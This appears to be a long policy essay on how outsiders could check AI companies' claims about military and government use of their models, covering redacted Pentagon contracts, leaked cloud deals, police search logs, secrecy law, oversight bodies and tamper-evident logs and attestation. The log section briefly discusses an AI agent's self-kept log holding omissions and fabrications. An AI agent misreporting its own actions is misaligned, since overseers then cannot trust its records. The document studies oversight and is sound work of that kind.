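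The 27 February amendment also contains the blacked-out "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this is weak evidence that the two companies lack oversight rights, because OpenAI's contract was the only one in the release for a classified network. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

The government justified its redactions partly by military secrecy and partly by corporate confidentiality. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, whether business information counts as confidential has depended largely on whether its owner customarily and actually keeps it private. Agencies normally consult the owner before releasing it. An AI company that wanted the public to check its terms could address the confidentiality concern by telling the Pentagon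 that it doesn't object to their release. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had not responded to a request for specific contract language.

### The agreements of May 2026

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published on 1 May 2026, announced deals with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies would put their AI on networks that handle secret and top secret data, for "lawful operational use". The announcement gave no other terms. It reported that 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, and had written tens of millions of prompts. These figures don't show how anyone used the models, but they suggest that the Department keeps at least some usage records.

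It was unclear whether all eight companies had signed contracts. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were still finalising the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) noted that some of the firms might not yet have full authorisation. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

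More is known about Google's terms, though only from press reports. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google confirmed amending its contract in late April. The Information, a technology news site, described the wording. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal force, so the Pentagon could use the system for those purposes without breaching the contract. Google could still truthfully tell the public that its contract addresses mass surveillance.

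*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI has said publicly that it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings. If both accounts are accurate, the two companies sell to the same customer on very different terms, a difference that the phrase "lawful operational use" does not reveal.

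In March, Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote to companies to ask which models they had supplied and whether anyone had trained or tested them for lethal autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance of Americans. On 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Secretary Hegseth for the full terms of all eight deals by 20 July, complaining that the Department had provided no details when asked earlier. Two of her questions address the weak points in OpenAI's published clauses: whether the language was still the same on 1 May as on 28 February, and whether the agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

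Senator Warren also urged seven AI companies to publish their contracts with the Department of Defense in full (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). OpenAI, which had published only excerpts, was not among them. Her letter to the companies argued that clauses that seem to prohibit surveillance can still leave the Department a great deal of leeway (Senator Warren's office, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill from October would go further by making the Department set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

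### Spending records and smaller purchases

Public spending data adds little. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through Other Transaction Agreements, flexible contracts outside the ordinary purchasing rules, and Poulson explains that the government's main spending website does not have to list them. He also reported that the Trump administration was phasing out anonymous access to the procurement database where outsiders used to find them. HigherGov, a commercial service that republishes procurement data, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's 2025 agreement, while the Pentagon had announced $200 million. The lower figure is probably the initial commitment.

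FOIA requests about smaller purchases have had mixed results. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes how the Air Force Research Laboratory sent the news site fully blacked-out pages about a generative AI contract on which it had spent more than $100,000. But 404 Media's *The Air Force Bought a Surveillance-Focused AI Chatbot* reports, based on internal Air Force documents, that a test chatbot, part of a $1.2 million deal, was meant to let intelligence analysts ask questions about aerial imagery. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, is suing five civilian agencies for records of how they use Palantir's systems on Americans' personal data.

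### Federal AI inventories

Civilian agencies must publish some of this information without being asked. An executive order of December 2020 required them to list their uses of AI, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later. Under White House guidance from April 2025, each agency updates its list every year. The list describes the purpose of each use and how far along it is, and flags "high-impact" uses, which are a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. These uses also require testing and an impact assessment.

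The Department of Defense does not have to list its AI uses individually in federal inventories, and intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. The inventories therefore don't cover the use of Claude in the war with Iran or anything OpenAI does on classified networks. They are more useful for policing and immigration, though their quality there has been uneven. GAO found in 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate entries.

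At least one supplier's promise can be compared with an agency's inventory of AI uses. In June 2020 Amazon stopped letting police use the face recognition in Rekognition, its image analysis service, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. In January 2024 the trade publication FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's inventory listed an FBI project to customise Rekognition. The FBI planned to search lawfully acquired images for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Amazon replied that Rekognition does many things besides comparing faces and that nothing in the entry showed a breach. The entry confirmed that the FBI was using Rekognition but did not specify which functions, so it could not show whether the FBI was using face recognition, the only function Amazon's promise covered.

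Inventories can also reveal suppliers that had not been named publicly. In January 2026 Wired reported that the Department of Homeland Security's list identified NEC, a Japanese company, as the maker of Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use to scan faces in the street. The same list included a Palantir tool that summarises tips from the public for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It mentioned commercially available language models but not which companies made them, so any AI company could deny, or not know, that its model was processing those tips.

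### Nimbus

Leaked contracts have provided a stricter test of one supplier's claims. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus serves ministries that agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It has also said that the work is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence.

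Israel's finance ministry had described the project differently in its announcement, as a cloud for the government, the defence establishment and others. In April 2024 TIME reported on a draft contract under which Google would bill the defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting, with a discount because of Nimbus. The defence ministry had its own entry point into Google's cloud. The copy TIME saw was unsigned, so it has the same weakness as P00003, and it did not show what the ministry ran there. The draft does not contradict Google's wording, but only because "not directed at" describes an intention, and a customer can use the service in other ways.

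The terms of Israel's cloud agreement with Google and Amazon leaked in October 2025. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which had also exposed Unit 8200's use of Azure, reported on Israeli finance ministry documents that included a finalised version. The agreement lets Israel put any data it likes on the cloud and bars the companies from suspending or restricting its access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. The exceptions are narrow, such as copyright infringement. Google and Amazon therefore could not have restricted Israel's access as Microsoft had restricted Unit 8200's a month before the leak.

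The reporters also described a payment code. If a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company was to send Israel a sum based on that country's dialling code, such as 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligation, and Google stood by its earlier account of the contract. A court order is one of the few ways outsiders might learn what a customer stored, and the payment would have alerted the customer to the order.

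Google's statement that ministries agree to its policy may be literally accurate, but it omits that the company had given up its main means of enforcing the policy, as the leaked terms show.

### What does publishing a contract prove?

A published contract can prove that a rule existed on a certain date, how it was worded, and what the supplier may do if the customer breaks it. This is enough to expose a claim about the contract that is false or, like Google's about Nimbus, omits something important, and it is sometimes enough to support a true one. OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance with its red lines would be much more credible if it published the "System Oversight" section of its contract and that section gave it the right to inspect logs.

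The contract text has to be complete. An amendment can replace a clause, and the original contract won't show the change. Contracts also often state which document prevails when two conflict, so a permission in the main agreement may override a ban in the usage policy. Excerpts that omit this ranking are of limited use. A classified annex could also change the meaning of a public clause, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

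Even the full text of a contract cannot show that the customer followed the rules in it. To find out, someone has to examine what the customer did, as outsiders have done with American police.

### Flock's search logs

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that read number plates and record where each car was seen. Thousands of American police departments use them, and many let departments elsewhere search their data. Flock said publicly that it did not work with ICE and that each department decided who could see its own data.

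The system records the time of each search, the officer's department, the number of camera networks searched and the reason the officer typed in. A nationwide search reaches every participating network, and each department can see the searches that reached its own cameras. A small town's log therefore includes searches from across the country, and anyone can ask the town for the log under state records law.

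Researchers obtained a log of Flock camera searches from the police in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to 404 Media. In May 2025 the site reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Some officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason. Flock could still say that it did not work with ICE, because local and state officers had run the searches. But ICE was benefiting from the cameras, and Flock's assurance had given people reason to think that it was not.

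In August, after reporters in Colorado found that federal border officers could search Flock's network, the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of ICE. He paused them and admitted that the company had "communicated poorly". In October the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that at least eight police agencies in the state had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched the data of about ten others that had not explicitly authorised it.

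These logs are unusually good evidence because thousands of departments hold overlapping copies, so no single agency can keep them all secret. They are weaker evidence of officers' purposes. "ICE" in the reason box might refer to a drug case, and many officers typed only "investigation", which could mean almost anything. Officers also have a reason to be vaguer now that they know reporters read the logs.

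## Who could check claims about secret use?

A records request produced Flock's search logs, but one can't be expected to produce the logs of a classified network. Someone with a security clearance would have to read those logs, and the government would then have to let that person tell the public some of what they found. Telephone and internet companies have fought for that kind of permission and mostly lost.

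### What a company may say about secret work

Employees who work on a classified contract sign nondisclosure agreements, and revealing what they learn can be a crime. Standard defence contracts also bar the supplier from releasing unclassified information about the contract without written approval. The Pentagon's prototype deals with AI companies fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules, so they don't automatically include this clause, but the government can ask for a similar one.

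The closest legal precedent concerns companies that receive secret demands for their customers' data. The FBI can send a national security letter for subscriber and billing records, and it can seek orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), some of which cover the content of messages. Both usually bar the company from telling anyone. Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of demands a company had received as classified. It relaxed this policy after NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, and in 2015 Congress amended Title 50 of the U.S. Code to give companies four options for reporting the demands they receive.

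| Report | What the company may count | Width of the bands | Age of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately | 1,000 | Letters from the last 180 days; orders at least 180 days old |
| Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately | 500 | The same |
| Twice a year | Everything together | 250 | The last 180 days |
| Once a year | Everything together | 100 | At least a year old |

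Every band starts at zero, so a company with one order and a company with 99 both report "0–99". A company that has received FISA orders but no letters can't say it has received no letters, as the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) explains. Under the first two options, a company must also wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product.

Some companies have tried to get around such bans with a warrant canary, a statement that they have received no secret order of a certain kind, which they delete when one arrives. Apple wrote in November 2013 that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, the provision the NSA was using to collect Americans' phone records. The sentence was missing from Apple's later reports. Reddit dropped a similar sentence in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.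 Readers inferred that orders had arrived, but a company might also remove such a sentence because its lawyers are cautious. Once removed, a canary can't signal later orders, and it can only cover events that the company can see.

In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013, with exact numbers, including zero where that was true, and narrow bands such as 1–99. Five months later the FBI replied that the information was classified, and Twitter sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech to pass, and still ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see, the judges accepted that the figures could show adversaries which channels the government was and was not watching. The Supreme Court declined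 to hear the case in January 2024. EFF called the ruling dangerous because it lets the government censor companies that never chose to take part in an investigation.

Unlike Twitter, an AI company that sells to the Pentagon chose to take part, so its right to speak is probably weaker. The reasoning in the Twitter case also implies that a denial can be as secret as an admission, because a company that announces that a certain agency doesn't use its model tells foreign spies something about that agency. OpenAI nevertheless announced that the NSA would not use its service, and the Department presumably had no objection. A government that can choose which denials to allow will tend to allow the reassuring ones, and the public cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a breach or obeying the law.

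### The Global Network Initiative

Internet companies have also let outsiders examine how they handle government demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after criticism of American companies' conduct in China. Members promise to protect free expression and privacy when a government asks them to hand over data or remove content.

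Every few years, each company picks a GNI-accredited assessor, often a law or consulting firm. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews its staff and studies how it handled a set of government demands. GNI's board, which includes companies as well as the other groups, uses the assessor's report to decide whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. GNI publishes the board's decision and a summary, but not the full report.

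Companies can withhold material that is legally privileged or commercially sensitive, and the law requires them to withhold the rest of what an assessor would need to check claims about secret use. In its first public report, in January 2014, GNI found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant, but acknowledged that US secrecy law had kept the assessors from examining national security demands, which Snowden's documents had recently brought to wide attention. EFF had resigned from GNI three months earlier, saying it could no longer endorse statements that depended on knowing what happened inside the companies.

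A GNI assessment differs from a review like Microsoft's because people outside the company see the detailed findings and vote on them. But the assessors ask how a company responds when a government wants its users' data, so even a thorough assessment could miss a government that was renting storage for intercepted calls, as Unit 8200 did while Microsoft was a GNI member.

### Who already has access

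A clearance alone does not give someone access to a classified file. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which in practice the government decides. If OpenAI hired an auditor with a top secret clearance, the Department could still refuse to show that auditor its logs. The people in the table below already have some right of access.

| Checker | Powers | Access | Who controls the job |
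|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Audits, investigations, subpoenas for contractors' documents | The Department's records, though the secretary can block work on operations or intelligence and must explain this to Congress | The president, who must give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal |
| Congressional committees | Subpoenas, hearings, control of money and of expiring laws | What agencies brief them on or hand over | Voters and party leaders |
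| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews and recommendations; asks the attorney general to subpoena outsiders | Agencies' classified records on counterterrorism | The president and Senate; the courts are considering removals |
| Outside directors of a foreign-owned contractor | Votes on the company's board and a seat on its security committee | The company's own classified work | The owner nominates them and the Pentagon approves them |

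Inspectors general have published the findings most like those needed to check an AI company's claim. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley that the agency had substantiated 12 cases of intentional misuse of its surveillance systems since 2003, several by employees who had spied on partners or former partners. The letter gave the number of cases and described the conduct without exposing the agency's operations. But it covered only intentional misuse, and the surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract is also limited to intentional conduct. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought and used phone location data, a finding that did not depend on whether they had meant to track Americans.

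Inspectors general work inside the departments they inspect, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without the required notice. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Members of Congress are more independent but less free to speak. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting their phone records, but could not correct the answer without revealing the programme. The public learned of it three months later from Snowden's leak. A senator who heard in a closed session that an AI company's claim was false would be in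 the same position.

A committee can publish findings about secret activities if it persists. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent years investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation programme and reviewed more than six million pages. In December 2014 it released a summary of about 500 pages, concluding that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress and the Justice Department. Before the release, the committee and the agency fought for months over what to black out, and CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using.

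Congress can also refuse to renew a law. ABC News reported in July 2026 (*Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension*) that senators had let a FISA surveillance power lapse over concerns about Bill Pulte, then acting director of national intelligence. The threat of a lapse is powerful, but using it to obtain one AI contract would be disproportionate.

### The privacy board without a quorum

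The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with cleared staff, was designed to do almost this job. It studies secret programmes and tells the public what it can. Its mandate covers only the executive branch's counterterrorism work, according to a district court's *Memorandum Opinion* on the board. It could therefore examine a model used to search Americans' travel records for terrorists, but probably not one used to choose targets in a war with Iran.

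The board's best-known finding concerned the programme that Wyden could not discuss. In 2014 it concluded that collecting phone records in bulk was illegal, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* recounts. It also said that it knew of no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended bulk collection the following year. Few other public bodies have publicly rejected officials' claims about both the legality and the effectiveness of a classified programme.

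The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump fired its Democratic members. The chair, whose term was ending anyway, also left, so the only remaining member was a Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reported that the board could then not open or close projects, but its staff could continue work the full board had already approved. Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in the district court in May 2025. The dispute was still before a court on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warned that it could affect other agencies too. The Supreme Court has since ended removal protections at independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) by Bureaucracy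 Times. That ruling makes the two members less likely to win in the end.

A win for LeBlanc would not by itself restore the quorum, because the board would have only two members after his return. The order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) let Felten stay no later than 29 January 2026, because his term had already expired.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's (PCLOB) reports on one surveillance programme suggest how much the board's membership matters. Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and it picks up some Americans' messages too. In 2023, Tucker reported for the Associated Press, a three-member Democratic majority recommended that agencies get court approval before reading Americans' communications. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance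 Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report published in April, lists Williams as the only member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Wyden dismissing the report as a call for more warrantless spying. The board replied that its staff were following rules it adopted while it had a quorum.

The difference between the two reports doesn't prove bias, because Congress tightened the programme's rules in 2024. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports the staff's finding that agencies followed the targeting rules more than 99.8% of the time. But those rules cover whose communications an agency sets out to collect, and the argument in 2023 was about what agencies did with the Americans' messages they already held. An AI company could likewise publish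 a high compliance rate for one rule while the public worried about another.

### Directors who answer to the Pentagon

Foreign companies own some American defence contractors. Britain's BAE Systems, for example, has a large American subsidiary that does classified work. To keep secrets from the owner, the Pentagon can require the subsidiary to appoint outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. They sit with cleared managers on a security committee, check that the owner isn't interfering, and help the company report each year to the Pentagon's security agency.

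These committees' reports are not public, and none of their findings has become well known. The closest public finding is about the agency that supervises them. GAO concluded in 2005 that the Pentagon could not ensure its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient.

The directors protect the government's secrets from the owner, so they have no duty to tell the public whether a company's claim is true. But the arrangement shows that the Pentagon will accept cleared directors on a private company's board who owe some of their duties to someone other than its owners. An AI company could propose cleared directors who also have a duty to object to any claim it makes about government use that they know is false. They could do that without revealing secrets, by refusing to approve the claim. They would still know only what the company knew, which at Anthropic was very little.

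### The auditors that six companies promised to hire

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

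The controls determine what the auditor checks. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they cover the capabilities and alignment of models, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. None of these concerns what a customer chooses to do. The accord would apply if a model on a classified network hacked another agency's computers on its own, but an analyst could have the same model profile protesters without any of the controls failing.

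An auditor might read "during deployment" broadly enough to cover military systems, but secrecy would then be an obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes unusually broad access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR has begun to get access like an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. But Anthropic's own employees cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, so this access does not let METR see it either.

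The accord is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The accord also leaves out four of the eight companies that the War Department announced in May as suppliers to its classified networks: Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection. The first three are large cloud hosts, and an auditor would look for logs of use at the host.

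Audit firms want rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor at another firm, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms sell audits. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from taking payment that depends on their findings or doing other significant business with the company they evaluate. It would also have them examine serious incidents of real-world harm, which could include a case like the Minab school strike. The controls in the accord do not mention such cases.

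### Should a company police the military?

Trump said at the signing that AI firms should police themselves, but his officials insist that the firms must not oversee the armed forces. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the auditors' deadlines. After the dispute with Anthropic, he said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins).

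The best argument for his view is accountability. Officers answer to a president whom voters can remove and to a Congress that controls their budget, while Anthropic's executives answer to its shareholders and directors. A company that monitored operations would also see only parts of them. It might mistake a rescue for a strike and, if it could switch off the model, do so while soldiers depended on it. Eight suppliers, each with its own policy, would make this worse.

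Critics reply that if the company doesn't check how the government uses its services, the government is left to check itself. The executive branch already writes or interprets, often in secret, the rules that OpenAI's contract cites. The inspectors and board members who might disagree have learned that the president can dismiss them. Congressional oversight depends on officials telling Congress the truth and on members being able to repeat what they hear. At the Clapper hearing, the Senate was given a false answer, and senators who knew it was false could not say so publicly.

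Toh and Mullins don't want a company in charge either. They argue that the Pentagon has rented so much of its technology that it has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions, and that the government should rebuild that capacity. Their argument supports Michael's point about who should make the rules but undermines any claim that the Pentagon can already check itself.

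Michael's argument is strongest against a company that writes the rules or can shut the service off. It is much weaker against an outside examiner, cleared by the government, who can only read records after the event and report whether a company's public statement was true, because that examiner would not be telling any commander what to do. The examiner should come from a public body or a pool that neither the Department nor the supplier controls. The privacy board would be the obvious model if it had a quorum, members with secure tenure and a mandate beyond counterterrorism.

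### What a cleared auditor could publish

Suppose a company claimed that the Department had not used its models for domestic surveillance, and a cleared auditor examined the claim. The auditor's opinion below, including its figures, is imaginary, but nothing in it would obviously help an enemy.

| Part | What the opinion could say |
|---|---|
| Claim | No one used the models to track, profile or monitor US persons, including with purchased data and including when this was not the main aim |
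| Scope | All accounts under one contract on two classified networks; not integrators' products, open-weight models, or what analysts did with answers elsewhere |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Tests | Compared the accounts with the list of authorised units; read 3,000 sessions chosen at random and all 1,200 that classifiers flagged; caught 44 of 50 fake breaches that a separate team had planted |
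| Assurance | Reasonable that only authorised units held accounts; limited on surveillance |
| Exceptions | Two flagged sessions met the definition, though the Department disagrees; logs for 3 to 19 March are missing; the Department refused access to one programme |
| Independence | Who chose the auditor, who paid, and how many sentences the Department removed |

The definition does most of the work, because it omits the word "intentionally", which weakened the surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract.

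The random sample could miss many breaches. If the auditor found none in 3,000 random sessions, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%, since at that rate the sample would miss every breach only about 5% of the time. But if the Department ran 20 million sessions in those six months, 0.1% would still be 20,000 sessions with breaches. The flagged sessions are a better place to look for rare breaches, and the planted breaches show how often the reviewers recognise one. The planted breaches should therefore resemble real surveillance, with dull requests and no incriminating words.

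The auditor could give only limited assurance on claims about surveillance because the logs often don't record analysts' purposes. The list of accounts is easier to check, so the auditor could give it the higher level, reasonable assurance.

The Department might object to publishing the exact number of exceptions and offer a band instead, as the 2015 law does for secret orders. A band of 0–99 would undermine the auditor's opinion, because readers could not tell whether there had been no breaches or 99. The same law lets the government and a company agree on another form of publication. An AI contract could include such an agreement, allowing the auditor to publish the exact number even when it is zero.

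## What can logs and cryptographic proofs establish?

The imaginary auditor could report the missing logs for 3 to 19 March only because there was evidence that they had once existed. A customer with something to hide would do better to delete the awkward entries and close the gap, so that nobody would know to ask about them. Computer scientists have ways to make that difficult. They can also let an outsider confirm which software a remote machine is running, which is called attestation, or count the kinds of work people do with an AI model without showing anyone their conversations. Logs and attestation suit secret systems better than most inspections, because very little information has to leave the building.

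### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log of this kind for AI systems. Each entry records one event, the time, and the hash of the previous entry. The program hashes all of this to get the entry's own hash.

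If someone deletes an entry from 3 March, the next entry still contains the deleted entry's hash, so a checker who recomputes the chain from the beginning finds a mismatch there. To hide the deletion, that person would have to recompute every later entry.

An administrator who runs both a hash-chained log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. The administrator can also cut off the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone else. An agency could send them every evening to an inspector general, who could later tell whether anyone had altered or removed any of the entries recorded by then. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the prompts, although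 the number of entries would show how busy the system was.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's decades-old method for time-stamping documents. Later designs arrange the hashes in a tree. The software hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. An agency could prove that one session belongs to a log of 20 million by showing only that session and about 25 hashes. An examiner could therefore check 50 sessions chosen at random without the agency having to open the rest, and the agency could not substitute invented ones.

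Such logs add little overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one designed to add less than a millisecond per event. It protects events that reach the recorder, but it explicitly does not aim to ensure that all of them do.

Verifying most claims about government use requires a complete log, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that hashing cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an analyst runs three permitted searches and a fourth, forbidden one that the software never records. The log is identical to one from an analyst who ran only the three permitted searches, so no test of the log alone can distinguish the two cases. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an AI agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected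 all 28.

A checker therefore needs a second record, kept by someone the first record's author does not control. In one of Zhao's hypothetical examples, a company's AI agent keeps a signed log of the emails it sends. The log passes every test and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The extra email doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule, since a person may have used the same account. But the auditor can use the mismatch to work out what to ask and which record to check for the answer.

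Anthropic's chief executive said that a human made the final decision in the strikes on Iran. A log might show that an officer's account approved a particular target at a particular second. Zhao would want a separate server to record the approval and exactly what the officer approved, because software that logs its own approvals could log one that nobody gave. Even then, the record would not show what the officer understood.

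### Remote attestation

A log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. An agency could install a version of the logger that ignores certain accounts while leaving every hash intact. Remote attestation lets an outsider detect the change in four steps.

1. Before the system goes into use, an examiner inspects the whole software package, including the classifier and the logger, and records its hash.
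2. When the server starts, a security chip hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The outsider sends a random number. The chip signs the measurements and the number together, using a key that nobody can extract from it. The number proves that the reply is new, and not a copy from a day when the right software was running.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the measurements with the examiner's hash.

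This could be done even on an air-gapped network, if the agency allowed someone to carry the number in and the signed reply out by hand.

Many chips also have an encrypted, protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use this area for audits in which the auditor and the AI company don't trust each other. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the test questions, both encrypted, so neither sees what the other loaded. The protected area runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the questions. Later, when someone uses the model in another protected area, each answer comes with a signed receipt linking it to the prompt and to the model that passed the audit.

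Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a car operator could use such receipts after a crash to prove which model had been driving. Similarly, if every AI-generated entry in a target list carried a receipt, investigators of a missile strike could tell which supplier's model had produced a given entry. Palantir or another integrator would have to pass the receipts along, and the Department would have to keep them.

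### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has the best-documented system of this kind in everyday use. Its *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company thought ordinary cloud services inadequate because, if a cloud AI service states that it doesn't log certain data, "there is generally no way for security researchers to verify this promise".

When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it requests a set of Apple's servers and checks their signed measurements against a public log of approved software. Apple can add releases to the log but can't remove one without detection. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can look for flaws or hidden logging. Apple's staff can't log in to the servers remotely, and only a fixed list of technical metrics can leave them.

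The security firm Trail of Bits praised the design, but its *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the measurements. Apple's later extension of the system to Google's data centres partly addresses this. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data now needs attestation that rests on at least two unrelated manufacturers, and the machines are listed in a public-style ledger that nobody can secretly edit. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

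Apple's design is hard to copy for a government customer for two reasons. First, Apple uses attestation to prove that no record of a request survives, while a checker of government use needs proof that a record does survive. That difference mostly depends on which software the examiner approves. The second is harder to remove. Apple's system works because the phone sends data only to servers that pass its check, but when an agency uses an AI model, the agency sends the data and has no reason to withhold it from its own server.

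An AI company could withhold its model from servers that aren't running approved software. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the company encrypts the model so that only a protected area whose software matches approved measurements can decrypt it. If the approved software included the company's classifiers, the agency could not run the model without them. But someone would have to release the key again whenever a server restarted. If the company could refuse, it would have much the same power that counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, power over a military system. If the cloud host held the key, the safeguard would be only as reliable as the host.

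The customer may also control the building where the servers run. Apple photographs the inside of each server at the factory, fits a tamper switch, and hides which server handles which person's request, so that a thief who breaks into one machine learns little. These measures would not stop an owner who had time to open every machine. Researchers have published several attacks on protected areas, some of them physical, and an intelligence agency could probably carry them out. Verification also requires trusting the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues had to trust Amazon, whose hardware they used and which also hosts Claude for the Pentagon.

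### What the proofs cost

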